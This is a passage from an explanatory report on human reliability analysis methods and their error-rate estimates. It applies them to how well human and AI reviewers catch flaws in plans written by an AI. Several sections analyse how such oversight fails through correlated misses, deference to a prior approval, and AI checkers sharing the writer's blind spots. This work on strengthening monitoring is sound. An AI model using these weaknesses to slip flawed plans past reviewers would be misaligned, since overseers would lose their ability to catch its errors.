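SPAR-H has only two nominal HEPs, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses "diagnosis" for all mental work, from interpreting a confusing situation to deciding to act. Checking someone's work would therefore start at 0.01, a tenth of THERP's rate for a routine check. Most tasks include both diagnosis and action, so the analyst calculates an HEP for each and combines them.

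The analyst adjusts each nominal HEP for eight performance shaping factors, some of which can lower it as well as raise it. The 2005 version uses these multipliers.

| Factor | Better than nominal | Worse than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 | Barely adequate 10, inadequate HEP = 1 |
| Stress | None | High 2, extreme 5 |
| Complexity | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 | Moderate 2, high 5 |
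| Experience and training | High 0.5 | Low 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action |
| Procedures | Written to aid diagnosis 0.5 | Poor 5, incomplete 20, none 50 |
| Ergonomics | Good 0.5 | Poor 10, missing or misleading 50 |
| Fitness for duty | None | Degraded 5, unfit HEP = 1 |
| Work processes | Good 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action | Poor 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action |

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to change a factor from nominal only if they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance. For instance, missing procedures don't justify a change if the person doesn't need them. Boredom comes under fitness for duty, and degraded fitness has a multiplier of 5. Whaley and colleagues also note that people are bad at extended monitoring and usually get worse after about 30 minutes.

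SPAR-H's original documents don't clearly explain where these numbers came from, but Boring and Blackman (2007) traced them in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. The 0.01 is THERP's median HEP for a control room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The 0.001 is the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for operating a switch by mistake, and several THERP entries match it. Most of the multipliers for harmful conditions come from comparing pairs of THERP entries. The developers took the figures for degraded fitness and poor work processes largely from HEART, and the one for good work processes from another method, CREAM. THERP didn't lower its HEPs for good conditions, so the developers set most of the multipliers below 1 by expert judgment.

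The matches are sometimes approximate. The complexity multipliers come from THERP's rates for responding to several alarms at once, with three alarms treated as nominal, four as moderately complex and six as highly complex. An analyst who rates a complicated set of instructions "highly complex" therefore assumes that they raise the error rate as much as three extra alarms do.

The 1995 version of SPAR-H set the multiplier for having no procedures at 10, although its developers took their comparison from THERP's table for checking, in which a checker without written materials misses twice as many errors. A later revision raised the multiplier to 50, using a different THERP entry. Losing written materials therefore raises a checker's miss rate from 0.10 to 0.20 in THERP, but raises the same person's HEP from 0.01 to 0.5 in SPAR-H.

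A few bad conditions together can push the result past 1. Incomplete procedures, high complexity and high stress multiply to 20 × 5 × 2, or 200, and 200 × 0.01 is 2. SPAR-H then uses a corrected formula, in which *N* is the nominal HEP and *F* is the product of the multipliers:

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N F}{N(F - 1) + 1}$$

Here the result is 2/2.99, or 0.67. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by *F* instead of multiplying the probability, so the result stays below 1 however large *F* becomes. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99, which is a probability of 0.67.

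The guidance applies the correction only when the plain product would exceed 1, so worse conditions can produce a lower HEP. Having no procedures and high stress gives a multiplier of 100 and an uncorrected HEP of exactly 1. The case above has twice that multiplier, but its corrected HEP is 0.67. Using the corrected formula throughout would avoid this and would barely change small HEPs.

There is also a suggested lower limit of 1 in 100,000. Whaley and colleagues justify it by comparison with heart attacks, which kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours. An HEP of one in a million can't be right if the operator is about as likely to die of a heart attack during the task.

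### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in October 2022, divides the mental work in a task into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Teamwork within a single crew counts as part of the first four. The analyst decides which functions a task needs, estimates the chance that each one fails, and combines these estimates into the chance that at least one fails.

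Twenty performance shaping factors affect these chances. Three of them together set a base HEP for each function: familiarity with the scenario, the availability and reliability of information, and the complexity of the task. When all three are favorable, the base is 0.0001 for detection and action, and 0.001 for understanding, decision-making and coordination between teams. The table shows how the base changes with familiarity alone.

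| Scenario | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine or well trained | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Trained on but rarely performed | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Has unfamiliar elements | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Extremely rare, with no plans or existing mental model | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
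| Bias toward a wrong strategy, or a wrong mental model | n/a | 0.026 | 0.026 | n/a |

Inspecting, comparing and checking all count as detection. A check also involves understanding if the person has to make sense of what they find. For a routine check that needs both, the chance of failure is about 0.0011. The fourth row includes noticing that something is wrong when this isn't part of the job. With the same two functions, the chance of failure there is 1 − (0.988 × 0.9), or 0.11, so familiarity alone changes it by a factor of about 100.

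The other 17 factors, such as training, staffing, interruptions and mental fatigue, have weights. A weight of 3 means that people made three times as many errors with the condition present as without it. The full formula for each function is

$$\text{HEP} = \text{base HEP} \times \left[1 + \sum_j (w_j - 1)\right] \times \frac{1}{R}$$

IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of the weights instead of multiplying them. With a base HEP of 0.1 and weights of 2 and 3, it multiplies the base by 1 + (2 − 1) + (3 − 1), or 4, for an HEP of 0.4. HEART's formula would multiply the base by 2 × 3, or 6, for an HEP of 0.6.

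*R* accounts for recovery, the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it in time. It is the closest term in the formula to a checker, and a check that misses a tenth of errors would correspond to an *R* of 10. The NRC gives no reference values because recovery depends so much on the situation. *R* is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. To do so, the analyst has to show that there is a way back to the failed step, that something will reveal the failure, that somebody is responsible for watching for it, and that enough time remains. The sample worksheet uses an *R* of 2, based on the analyst's judgment.

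The NRC is also cautious about *R* because the error data behind the base HEPs and weights came from people who were already verifying their own work or having colleagues check it. The lowest HEPs assume a crew with both peer checking and supervision, so adding a further credit for an ordinary check would count it twice. For the same reason, the 0.0011 for a routine check isn't comparable to THERP's 0.10, which is for a single checker whose own work nobody checks.

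IDHEAS-ECA treats running out of time separately. The analyst estimates how long different crews take to do the task and how much time is available, then calculates the probability that a crew needs more time than it has. In one of the NRC's examples, half the crews finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. If exactly 40 minutes are available, the chance of running out is 0.05, which raises the task's HEP from 0.01 to nearly 0.06. Feeling rushed is one of the 17 factors and has its own weight.

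The numbers come mainly from a database that Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra compiled for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. The database combines records from nuclear plants and simulators, operating data from other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. Twenty of the draft's 27 tables cover one performance shaping factor each. The rest cover topics such as the lowest error rates anyone achieved, factors acting in combination, and how people recover from errors.

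This is a much broader base of evidence than Swain and Guttmann had, but it still has gaps. Where studies showed that a condition does harm but gave no numbers, the NRC uses a placeholder weight of 1.1. Where there were numbers but no way to convert them into error rates, it uses 1.2. A weight this close to 1 may therefore mean that the size of the effect is unknown rather than small.

### INTENT and the checker who lets it pass

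An older method, *INTENT*, has an entry for a different failure by checkers, in which they see a discrepancy but decide to let it go. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) tried to assign probabilities to such decisions, which they thought most risk assessments left out.

The researchers had almost no data on how often errors of intention occur. They searched a large databank of nuclear error rates and found nothing on them. They also read more than 250 reports of plant incidents involving human error, which helped them identify what people do wrong but not how often. From these sources they listed 20 errors. Seven human factors specialists then estimated the probability of each error with every condition as good as possible, and again with every condition as bad as possible.

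| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers doing quality assurance tolerate a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
| Tolerate an out-of-range situation with minor consequences | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Notice the symptoms but interpret them wrongly | 0.0042 | 0.10 |
| Violate a procedure and devise one's own formula | 0.0016 | 0.047 |

To place a particular site between the two extremes, the analyst rates 11 factors from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). INTENT weights the ratings according to how much each factor matters for that error, and adds them up to a score *x* between 100 and 500. The HEP follows from

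$$\ln \text{HEP} = \frac{\ln U + \ln L}{2} + \frac{\ln U - \ln L}{3.29}\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{500 - x}{400}\right)$$

where *L* and *U* are the best-case and worst-case probabilities and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a position on the bell curve. A middling score of 300 makes the last term zero. For the checker, this leaves the geometric mean of 0.0012 and 0.12, which is 0.012.

In a worked example, Gertman and colleagues calculate an HEP of 0.011 for staff using their own formulas at a plant with a history of ignoring procedures. They mistakenly combine the bounds for this error with the factor weights for another, but the correct weights also give 0.011. The same plant's ratings give a probability of about 0.017 that a checker tolerates a discrepancy.

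The miss rate includes both flaws that reviewers don't notice and flaws they notice but let pass. If *m* is the chance of not noticing a flaw and *t* the chance of letting it pass once noticed, the miss rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*. With THERP's 0.10 for *m*, the miss rate is about 0.11 when *t* is 0.012 and about 0.21 when *t* is 0.12, the worst case. This assumes that THERP's 0.10 covers only failures to notice, which is unclear from the handbook.

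The INTENT figures are the opinions of seven specialists about unspecified plants, and each was free to imagine which conditions were good or bad. Gertman and colleagues recommend using the figures cautiously until field data can replace them. They also say the rates apply once someone is in a situation that invites the error. For the checker, that presumably means having a discrepancy in front of them.

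### Should the factors be multiplied?

Suppose an error has a probability of 0.01 under good conditions, 0.03 when people are tired and 0.05 when the instructions are bad. If the effects multiply, the human error probability (HEP) for tired people with bad instructions is 0.01 × 3 × 5 = 0.15. If the effects add, it is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.07. Finding out which estimate is closer requires an experiment with both conditions present.

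The difference between multiplying and adding effects grows with the number of factors. In the HEART example of the bypass line, multiplying five effects raised the human error probability (HEP) from 0.003 to 0.27. If the effects were added, as IDHEAS-ECA adds its weights, the HEP would be 0.032.

Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, asked eight people who had developed or studied these methods why most of the methods multiply. The interviewees generally agreed that there was no strong mathematical reason. THERP multiplied, and later methods did the same. Some also liked that multiplying gives higher, more cautious HEPs. When told that results can exceed 1, the interviewees tended to see this as a sign that the situation needed fixing, not as a fault in the arithmetic.

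That attitude is reasonable for someone who wants to know which conditions to improve, but much less so for someone who needs the miss rate itself to decide whether one check is enough.

The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed tend to support adding the effects of different conditions. Studies of pairs of conditions, such as heat and noise, had mixed results but very rarely found a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because most of the studies looked at only one or two factors, and some measured general performance rather than error probability. Effects that add on one of these scales need not add on the other. For example, a study of personnel from a US Army management training department found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness in their effects on job performance, which is not an error probability.

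The same problem of scale affects how Baweja and colleagues classify the methods. SLIM, in which experts rate and weight the factors for a task, multiplies on the probability scale like the other methods, but they count it as an exception because it adds up the weighted ratings. SLIM then sets the logarithm of the HEP equal to a linear function of that sum, and adding to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the number itself.

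IDHEAS-ECA can produce an HEP above 1 even though it adds its weights, because the total still multiplies the base HEP. With a base of 0.3 for understanding an extremely rare event, weights of 2 and 3 give 1.2. Baweja and colleagues simulated various combinations of factors and found that the HEP exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on which function was failing. HEART's formula also has no upper limit. For a complex task of type C in a fully unfamiliar situation, it gives 0.16 × 17, or 2.7.

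### One cause, counted twice

All but one of the interviewees thought that the factors depend on one another, though the methods mostly treat them as independent. "Independent" can mean that one condition doesn't change the effect of another, so that tiredness does the same damage whether or not the instructions are bad. Experiments on pairs of conditions test this. It can also mean that the conditions don't cause each other or tend to occur together. Conditions at work often aren't independent in this second sense. For example, short deadlines cause stress, and poor training makes a task more complex for the person doing it.

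An analyst who applies factors for both a cause and its effect counts the same problem twice. In the bypass example, the operator is unaware of the hazards because of inexperience, yet the analyst multiplies by 1.8 for inexperience and by 3.4 for misjudging the risk. Without the 3.4, the HEP falls from 0.27 to 0.08. The rumors of closure may also have caused both the conflict of objectives and the low morale.

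Whaley and colleagues try to prevent double counting by asking what the main difficulty is. If a crew has only five minutes to act, the analyst should mark down available time and leave complexity alone. If the crew instead faces several malfunctions and contradictory readings, the analyst should mark down complexity and leave available time alone. The analyst should mark down both only if each would be a serious problem without the other. The NRC advises assessing the three base factors first and then leaving out any other factor that describes the same difficulty. For instance, if a procedure makes operators choose among several strategies, that counts as task complexity and not also as a procedure that requires judgment.

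Double counting can also happen when the task type already includes a condition. HEART's type A task is already unfamiliar and done at speed, so adding the multipliers for unfamiliarity and shortage of time would count both conditions twice. Type D already includes scant attention, so it is doubtful whether a distracted checker should also get the full multiplier for distraction.

Baweja and colleagues found only one method, CREAM, that explicitly models such links between factors. In CREAM, working conditions depend on five other factors, including available time and training. If at least four of the five make performance worse, the analyst may have to mark down working conditions too. This adjustment accounts for the link but can make the double counting worse, because a single underlying problem then affects yet another factor.

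### Who decides how much of a condition applies

In HEART the analyst sets *P* by judgment, often after talking to people at the plant, because nobody can observe it directly. Small disagreements about *P* can change the HEP considerably. If a second analyst agreed with every condition in the bypass example but set each *P* 0.2 lower, the HEP would drop from 0.27 to 0.12. If a third set each *P* 0.2 higher, up to the maximum of 1, the HEP would rise to 0.46.

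It isn't clear what *P* means. Bell and Williams describe it as the proportion of the condition that applies when someone does the task, while Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition is present at all. Both readings give the same average HEP, but they describe different situations. Suppose a routine task has a nominal HEP of 0.02 and a *P* of 0.3 for unfamiliarity. If *P* is a degree, every attempt is somewhat unfamiliar and has an HEP of 0.116. If *P* is a likelihood, seven attempts in ten have an HEP of 0.02 and the other three have an HEP of 0.34. A plant could greatly reduce errors by identifying the unfamiliar jobs and giving them to someone else, but only in the second case.

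SPAR-H uses a few named levels instead of a sliding scale, which makes the choice simpler but the steps between levels larger. A "poor" procedure has a multiplier of 5 and an "incomplete" one has 20, and Whaley and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to tell apart. IDHEAS-ECA has named conditions and, for some of them, a scale from 1 to 10. Its written benchmarks at least give two analysts a common reference for judging the situation.

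## When one miss makes another more likely

A designer who finds a 10% miss rate too high might add a second reviewer with the same rate. Both reviewers will miss a given flaw only 1% of the time (10% of 10%) if the second catches the flaws the first one missed as often as any others. But whatever hid a flaw from the first reviewer may also hide it from the second, who may also read less carefully because a colleague has already approved the plan.

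HRA allows for this with a conditional HEP, the probability of failing a task after failing an earlier, related one. The chance that both reviewers miss a flaw is the first reviewer's miss rate times the second's conditional miss rate. In the 1980 draft handbook from Sandia National Laboratories, Swain and Guttmann recommend calculating conditional HEPs from records of how often people fail the second task after failing the first. Such records rarely exist, so Swain and Guttmann also provide a model for estimating conditional HEPs.

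### Five levels of dependence

THERP divides dependence into five levels. In the equations below, *k* is the HEP for the second task on its own. The last two columns apply the equations to two checkers who each have a miss rate of 0.1.

| Dependence | Conditional HEP | Second checker's conditional miss rate | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
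| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Each dependence level moves the HEP a fixed fraction of the way from *k* to 1: one twentieth for low, one seventh for moderate and one half for high. This limits how much even an excellent second checker can help. Two checkers who each miss one error in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if they were independent, but about one in 2,000 under high dependence.

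When the two tasks have the same HEP, this fraction equals the correlation between the two failures. A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means they always happen together. High dependence is therefore a correlation of 0.5, and THERP's levels can be compared with evidence from elsewhere.

Swain and Guttmann give no set rules for choosing a level. They advise a higher one when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they involve the same system, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one.

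Their main illustration is a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way, the dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding upward instead of downward the second time reduces it to low, although a badly written 3 may still look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, the two additions are practically independent. For misread instructions, dependence remains high or complete even after a wait, because people tend to interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way every time. Dependence is also complete when a client gives a tax firm false but believable records, because the firm has nothing to check them against.

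### What a second or third check adds

Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment in which Harris and Chaney had electronics plant personnel inspect products repeatedly. The inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two.

| Inspection | Total found | Total if inspections were independent | Share of remaining defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
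| First | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Second | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| Third | 75% | 83% | 63% |

Three independent inspections would have left 17% of the defects undetected, but the three actual inspections left 25%. Inspections after the third were much less effective, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing.

For routine work in a nuclear plant, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between successive checkers. With the usual single-checker miss rate of 0.10, the equation gives a second checker a 0.55 chance of missing an error that the first missed, which they round to 0.5. Two checkers together then miss 5% of errors. They do not lower this rate for additional checkers.

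The experiment only partly supports these rules. The second inspection corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, somewhat below high dependence. The third found as many defects as the second, and this result doesn't support giving a third checker no credit. Swain and Guttmann argue that the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas a third checker in a plant expects to find nothing wrong and may regard the job as make-work. This is plausible, and someone asked to review an AI's plan after two colleagues have approved it might well feel the same way. But the argument rests on judgment, and trials of double-checking in medicine, covered later, are more direct evidence.

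Whaley and colleagues explain that under SPAR-H, analysts must assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless they have a compelling reason to go lower. At those minimum levels, three checkers with a basic miss rate of 0.1 would all miss about 1.3% of errors, compared with 5% under THERP. The rule covers only checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters. For example, dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form.

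### Where the weights came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions of one twentieth, one seventh and one half because the answers looked believable. They also tried a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks with HEPs of 0.003 under low dependence, it gave a joint failure probability of 0.00004, which they thought unrealistically small. The fractions they chose give 0.00016. They tried dividing the range into quarters too, but this put low dependence much too far from independence. They called their chosen fractions interim values and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem.

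Analysts have now used the equations unchanged for more than forty years. At a conference in July 2026, Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, pointed out that the weights had no documented technical basis and tried to estimate them from an experiment. Student operators started up a reactor on a simplified simulator. If *w* students fail one action and *m* of them also fail the next, the degree of dependence is

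$$a = \frac{m/w - k}{1 - k}$$

For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the 14% that THERP uses for moderate dependence. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two students failing both actions. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. The lowest estimate comes from one student in five, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%.

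The range may also be too high. Yang and Park give these eight pairs as examples, and each had at least one double failure. A pair with none would have had an estimate of zero. They had to use SPAR-H's 0.001 for *k* because the experiment couldn't provide an HEP free of dependence. If the students' true HEPs were higher than that, the estimates should be lower. The study is also weak evidence about a second checker, because it concerns successive actions by one person.

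Yang and Park then looked for conditions that affect dependence. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, which fits THERP's guidance about distance. But it was about 28 points higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental work. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be parts of one task, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. They describe all of this as preliminary.

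The equations also conflict with the laws of probability unless the two HEPs are equal, as Herberger and Boring (2016) showed in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. Suppose a checker without written materials misses 20% of errors, and a colleague who then measures the same items with an instrument misses 1%. Under high dependence, the colleague misses 50.5% of the errors that got past the first checker, so 10.1% of all errors get past both. That is impossible if the colleague misses only 1% of all errors. Herberger and Boring's own numerical example confuses the chance of both failures with the conditional probability, but their objection is sound.

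An analyst could avoid the contradiction by treating the 1% as the colleague's miss rate when working alone. THERP's equations then imply that the rate rises to 10.5% when the colleague follows another checker. It is hard to believe that someone taking a measurement would be about ten times as likely to miss a problem because somebody else had looked at the item first.

Herberger and Boring also criticize THERP for leaving out negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann knew this could happen, for instance between rivals, but thought it rare in plants where people cooperate. A designer might create negative dependence by telling a second reviewer to focus on the kinds of flaw the first tends to miss.

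### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Two reviewers can miss the same flaws without knowing about each other. Software engineers ran into a similar problem when they had separate teams write different programs for the same safety-critical job, hoping that the programs wouldn't fail together. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) recounts experiments showing that failures of such programs could not be assumed independent. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, both will generally fail on the same demand more often than once in a million. The explanation, known as the Eckhardt-Lee model, is that some demands are harder than others for any program to handle.

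The same reasoning works for reviewers. Suppose that half the flaws in a set of plans are easy, with a miss rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 60%. The average miss rate is 31%, and squaring it suggests that two reviewers working separately will both miss 9.6% of flaws. In fact, both miss 0.04% of the easy flaws and 36% of the hard ones, which averages 18%. The general formula is

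$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where *m* is each reviewer's average miss rate and θ is the miss rate for a particular flaw. The covariance is positive when the flaws that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Here it is 0.084, which makes up the difference between 9.6% and 18%.

The second reviewer misses 58% of the flaws that the first one missed, though neither has influenced the other. A third would miss 60% of the flaws that both missed, because nearly all of those are hard ones. The correlation between the first two reviewers' misses is 0.39, which happens to match the figure for Harris and Chaney's second inspection. Difficulty alone could therefore explain their result just as well as a loss of motivation could.

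The formula also shows how to choose a second reviewer. Someone with the same weak spots but half the miss rates, 1% for easy flaws and 30% for hard ones, would reduce the share of flaws that both reviewers miss from 18% to 9%. Someone with the opposite weak spots, who misses 60% of the flaws that are easy for the first reviewer and 2% of the hard ones, would reduce it to 1.2%, even though this person is no better than the first reviewer on average.

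Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case where multiplying is safe. Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has a shutdown system with about 100,000 lines of code, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired system that might have no design faults. Suppose the main system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a design fault. The chance that both fail through design faults on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. The two figures can be multiplied because learning that the backup has a fault would not change the chance that the main system fails on a particular demand. An assessor who is unsure of both figures still has to consider whether one mistaken belief could have made both too low.

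A short program could back up a plan reviewer in a similar way by blocking one kind of dangerous step, such as deleting files outside a project folder. It would not catch other kinds of flaw.

### One reviewer, several steps

Dependence also affects a single person's decisions on successive steps. Swain and Guttmann give an example from the Reactor Safety Study, in which a technician checks the calibration of three instruments. There is a 0.01 chance that he sets up his test equipment wrongly, which would make all three instruments seem to need adjusting. He adjusts the first without suspicion. When the second also seems to be off, there is a 0.9 chance that he realizes the fault is in his equipment. If he doesn't, he adjusts the second and third as well. The chance that he miscalibrates all three is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If the three errors were independent, each with an HEP of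 0.01, the chance would be 0.000001.

An AI that starts from a wrong assumption may likewise repeat a flaw in several steps of a plan. A reviewer who shares the assumption, or accepts it early on, has little reason to question the later steps. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence between larger tasks to this kind of mistaken mindset, which persists from one task to the next. Information that contradicts the mindset can correct it. Whaley and colleagues regard independence as normal between such tasks and expect analysts to justify any dependence, whereas THERP treats dependence as normal between the small steps within a task.

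Dependence between steps isn't always harmful. Suppose a plan contains two flaws and the reviewer has a miss rate of 0.1 for each. If the misses are independent, the reviewer misses both flaws 1% of the time and at least one of them 19% of the time. Under high dependence, the reviewer misses both 5.5% of the time but misses at least one only 14.5% of the time, because the misses are concentrated in fewer plans. Dependence therefore makes failure less likely if either flaw alone would ruin the plan, but more than five times as likely if the plan fails only when both flaws get through.

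### Limits on the credit for human checks

Multiplying the probabilities of several human errors can give a result too low to be believable. Many nuclear analysts therefore use a minimum joint HEP, a floor under the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to good-practice guidance that suggested a floor of about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower figure. Later guidance sometimes lowered the floor to 1 in a million. Presley and colleagues say neither value has a particular technical basis.

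The main argument for a floor is that HRA leaves out some causes that could make a whole series of actions fail, such as a sudden illness or a poor safety culture. A floor also keeps an important sequence from dropping out of the analysis because somebody wrongly assumed independence. The main argument against it is that it can distort the ranking of risks, since a sequence with two or three chances to recover may get the same probability as one with four or five.

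A floor can also count one cause twice. Suppose the same heart attack would make two different combinations of actions fail. If each combination has a floor of 1 in 100,000, the floors add up to 2 in 100,000, even though one heart attack accounts for both. Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main estimate and using it to test whether it would change the decision.

These floors hardly matter for people who review plans. Two THERP checkers together miss 5% of errors, which is 5,000 times the higher floor. Five fully independent reviewers, each missing 10% of errors, would only just reach that floor.

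Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to estimate the combined protection from separate safeguards between a fault and an accident. A safeguard's risk reduction factor is one divided by its probability of failing when needed, so a checker with a miss rate of 0.1 would have a factor of 10. Adding a second, independent checker with the same miss rate would raise the combined factor to 100. If the second checker's miss rate is instead THERP's 0.5, the combined factor is only 20.

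Close colleagues may deserve even less credit than that. *Accounting for Human Error Probability in SIL Verification Calculations* (Bridges and Thomas, 2012) counts people who have worked together for more than three days as one person, because trust builds quickly. By this standard, a second reviewer from the same team would add nothing. Bridges and Thomas are process-safety consultants who drew on THERP, on a training course by Swain and on their own observations. They give no data for the three-day limit.

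They also argue that the analysis should include human errors that disable a safeguard, such as leaving a valve shut after a test. They put the average error rate at about 0.02 per step. Relief valves come back from maintenance with unsafe errors at about this rate, despite multiple checks and strictly enforced procedures.

Suppose a technician services two redundant safety instruments one after the other and has a 0.02 chance of disabling the first. Under high dependence, the chance of then disabling the second is 0.51, so the chance of disabling both is about 0.01. This limits their combined risk reduction factor to about 100, compared with 2,500 if the errors were independent. Servicing the instruments on different days would reduce the dependence, but most sites that the consultants visit don't do this because of the staffing cost.

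### Pairing a human reviewer with an AI checker

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI checker would make a good second reviewer for laboratory safety because it is so unlike a person. The paper responds to a benchmark on which no AI model exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Because AI models don't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency, Radpour expects their errors to be only weakly correlated with human errors, so even a mediocre model would catch many of the hazards that people overlook. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, Radpour calculates that the two together will miss only 6%.

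The 6% is 20% × 30%, which assumes the two misses are uncorrelated. Radpour doesn't measure the correlation, and a nonzero correlation could change the result a lot, even with the same two miss rates.

| Correlation between human and AI misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible) | 20.0% |

If the correlation is as low as 0.1, Radpour is right that the AI helps a great deal. At 0.5, about two thirds of the expected benefit is gone. At the highest possible value, the AI catches only what the person would have caught without it.

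Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that pairing people with AI can help, but it doesn't show how correlated their errors are. Measuring that would require having the person and the AI judge the same cases separately and counting the errors they share.

Radpour's reasons for expecting a weak correlation mostly concern attention. An AI checker may well catch a flaw that a tired person skipped, but some flaws aren't visible in the plan. If a plan wrongly but plausibly states that a database has a backup, neither a person nor an AI who sees only the plan can detect the error, just as the tax firm couldn't detect false records. Suppose 10% of flaws are like this and misses on the rest are independent. With the same overall miss rates of 20% and 30%, both would miss 12.2% of flaws, about twice Radpour's figure. Giving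 the AI checker access to the database would help more here than a more capable model.

Radpour concedes that errors become correlated when people uncritically defer to an AI. A reviewer who sees the AI's approval first may read the plan less carefully, like any second checker who trusts the first. Asking the reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's verdict would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with flaws that are hard for both the reviewer and the AI to detect.

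The calculation also counts every hazard the AI finds as caught, which is true only if the person acts on the warning. In Radpour's example, the AI alone catches 14% of all hazards. If the person dismisses a third of those warnings, the share of hazards that get through rises from 6% to 10.7%. Radpour treats false alarms only as friction, but a reviewer who has seen many of them may start to dismiss real warnings too.

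An AI checker may also miss the same kinds of flaws as the AI that wrote the plan, especially if both are the same model. Its miss rate on flaws in that AI's plans could then be well above the 30% in Radpour's example, even if its errors were uncorrelated with the human reviewer's.

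## How well the predictions match observed errors

A test of HRA can measure accuracy or agreement. Accuracy is how close predicted HEPs come to observed error rates, and agreement is how close analysts' predictions come to one another. Neither guarantees the other. If ten analysts all read 0.01 from the same table but people make the error three times in ten, the analysts agree perfectly and their predictions are all too low by a factor of 30.

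### Kirwan's test against known error rates

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI (a quick screening method), all widely used in the British nuclear industry. He chose 30 tasks with known error rates from a database, and all but one of the rates came from observing people in plants or simulators. Thirty analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the HEPs from written descriptions of the tasks. All had experience with the method they used.

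*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that, on average, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of 10 of the known rate. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to drug errors, mentions that individual analysts ranged from 60% to 87%. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the known rates. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) summarize the result as reasonable accuracy for all three methods, with none clearly the best.

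"Within a factor of 10" is a generous standard. For a task with a true HEP of 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 meets it. Even so, more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of 10. An analyst who estimated 0.01 for every task would score well on any set of tasks with ordinary error rates. The correlations are better evidence that the methods work, because an analyst can't produce a correlation by giving the same answer every time.

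The factor-of-10 standard is nearly useless for checkers, whose miss rates are high. If a reviewer misses 30% of flaws, any estimate from 3% to 100% meets the standard, a range that includes both an excellent reviewer and one who approves everything.

Kirwan's analysts were also poor judges of their own accuracy, so an analyst's confidence in an HEP is a poor reason to trust it. Boring and colleagues put the overlap between perceived and actual accuracy at only 23%, with overconfidence and underconfidence equally common.

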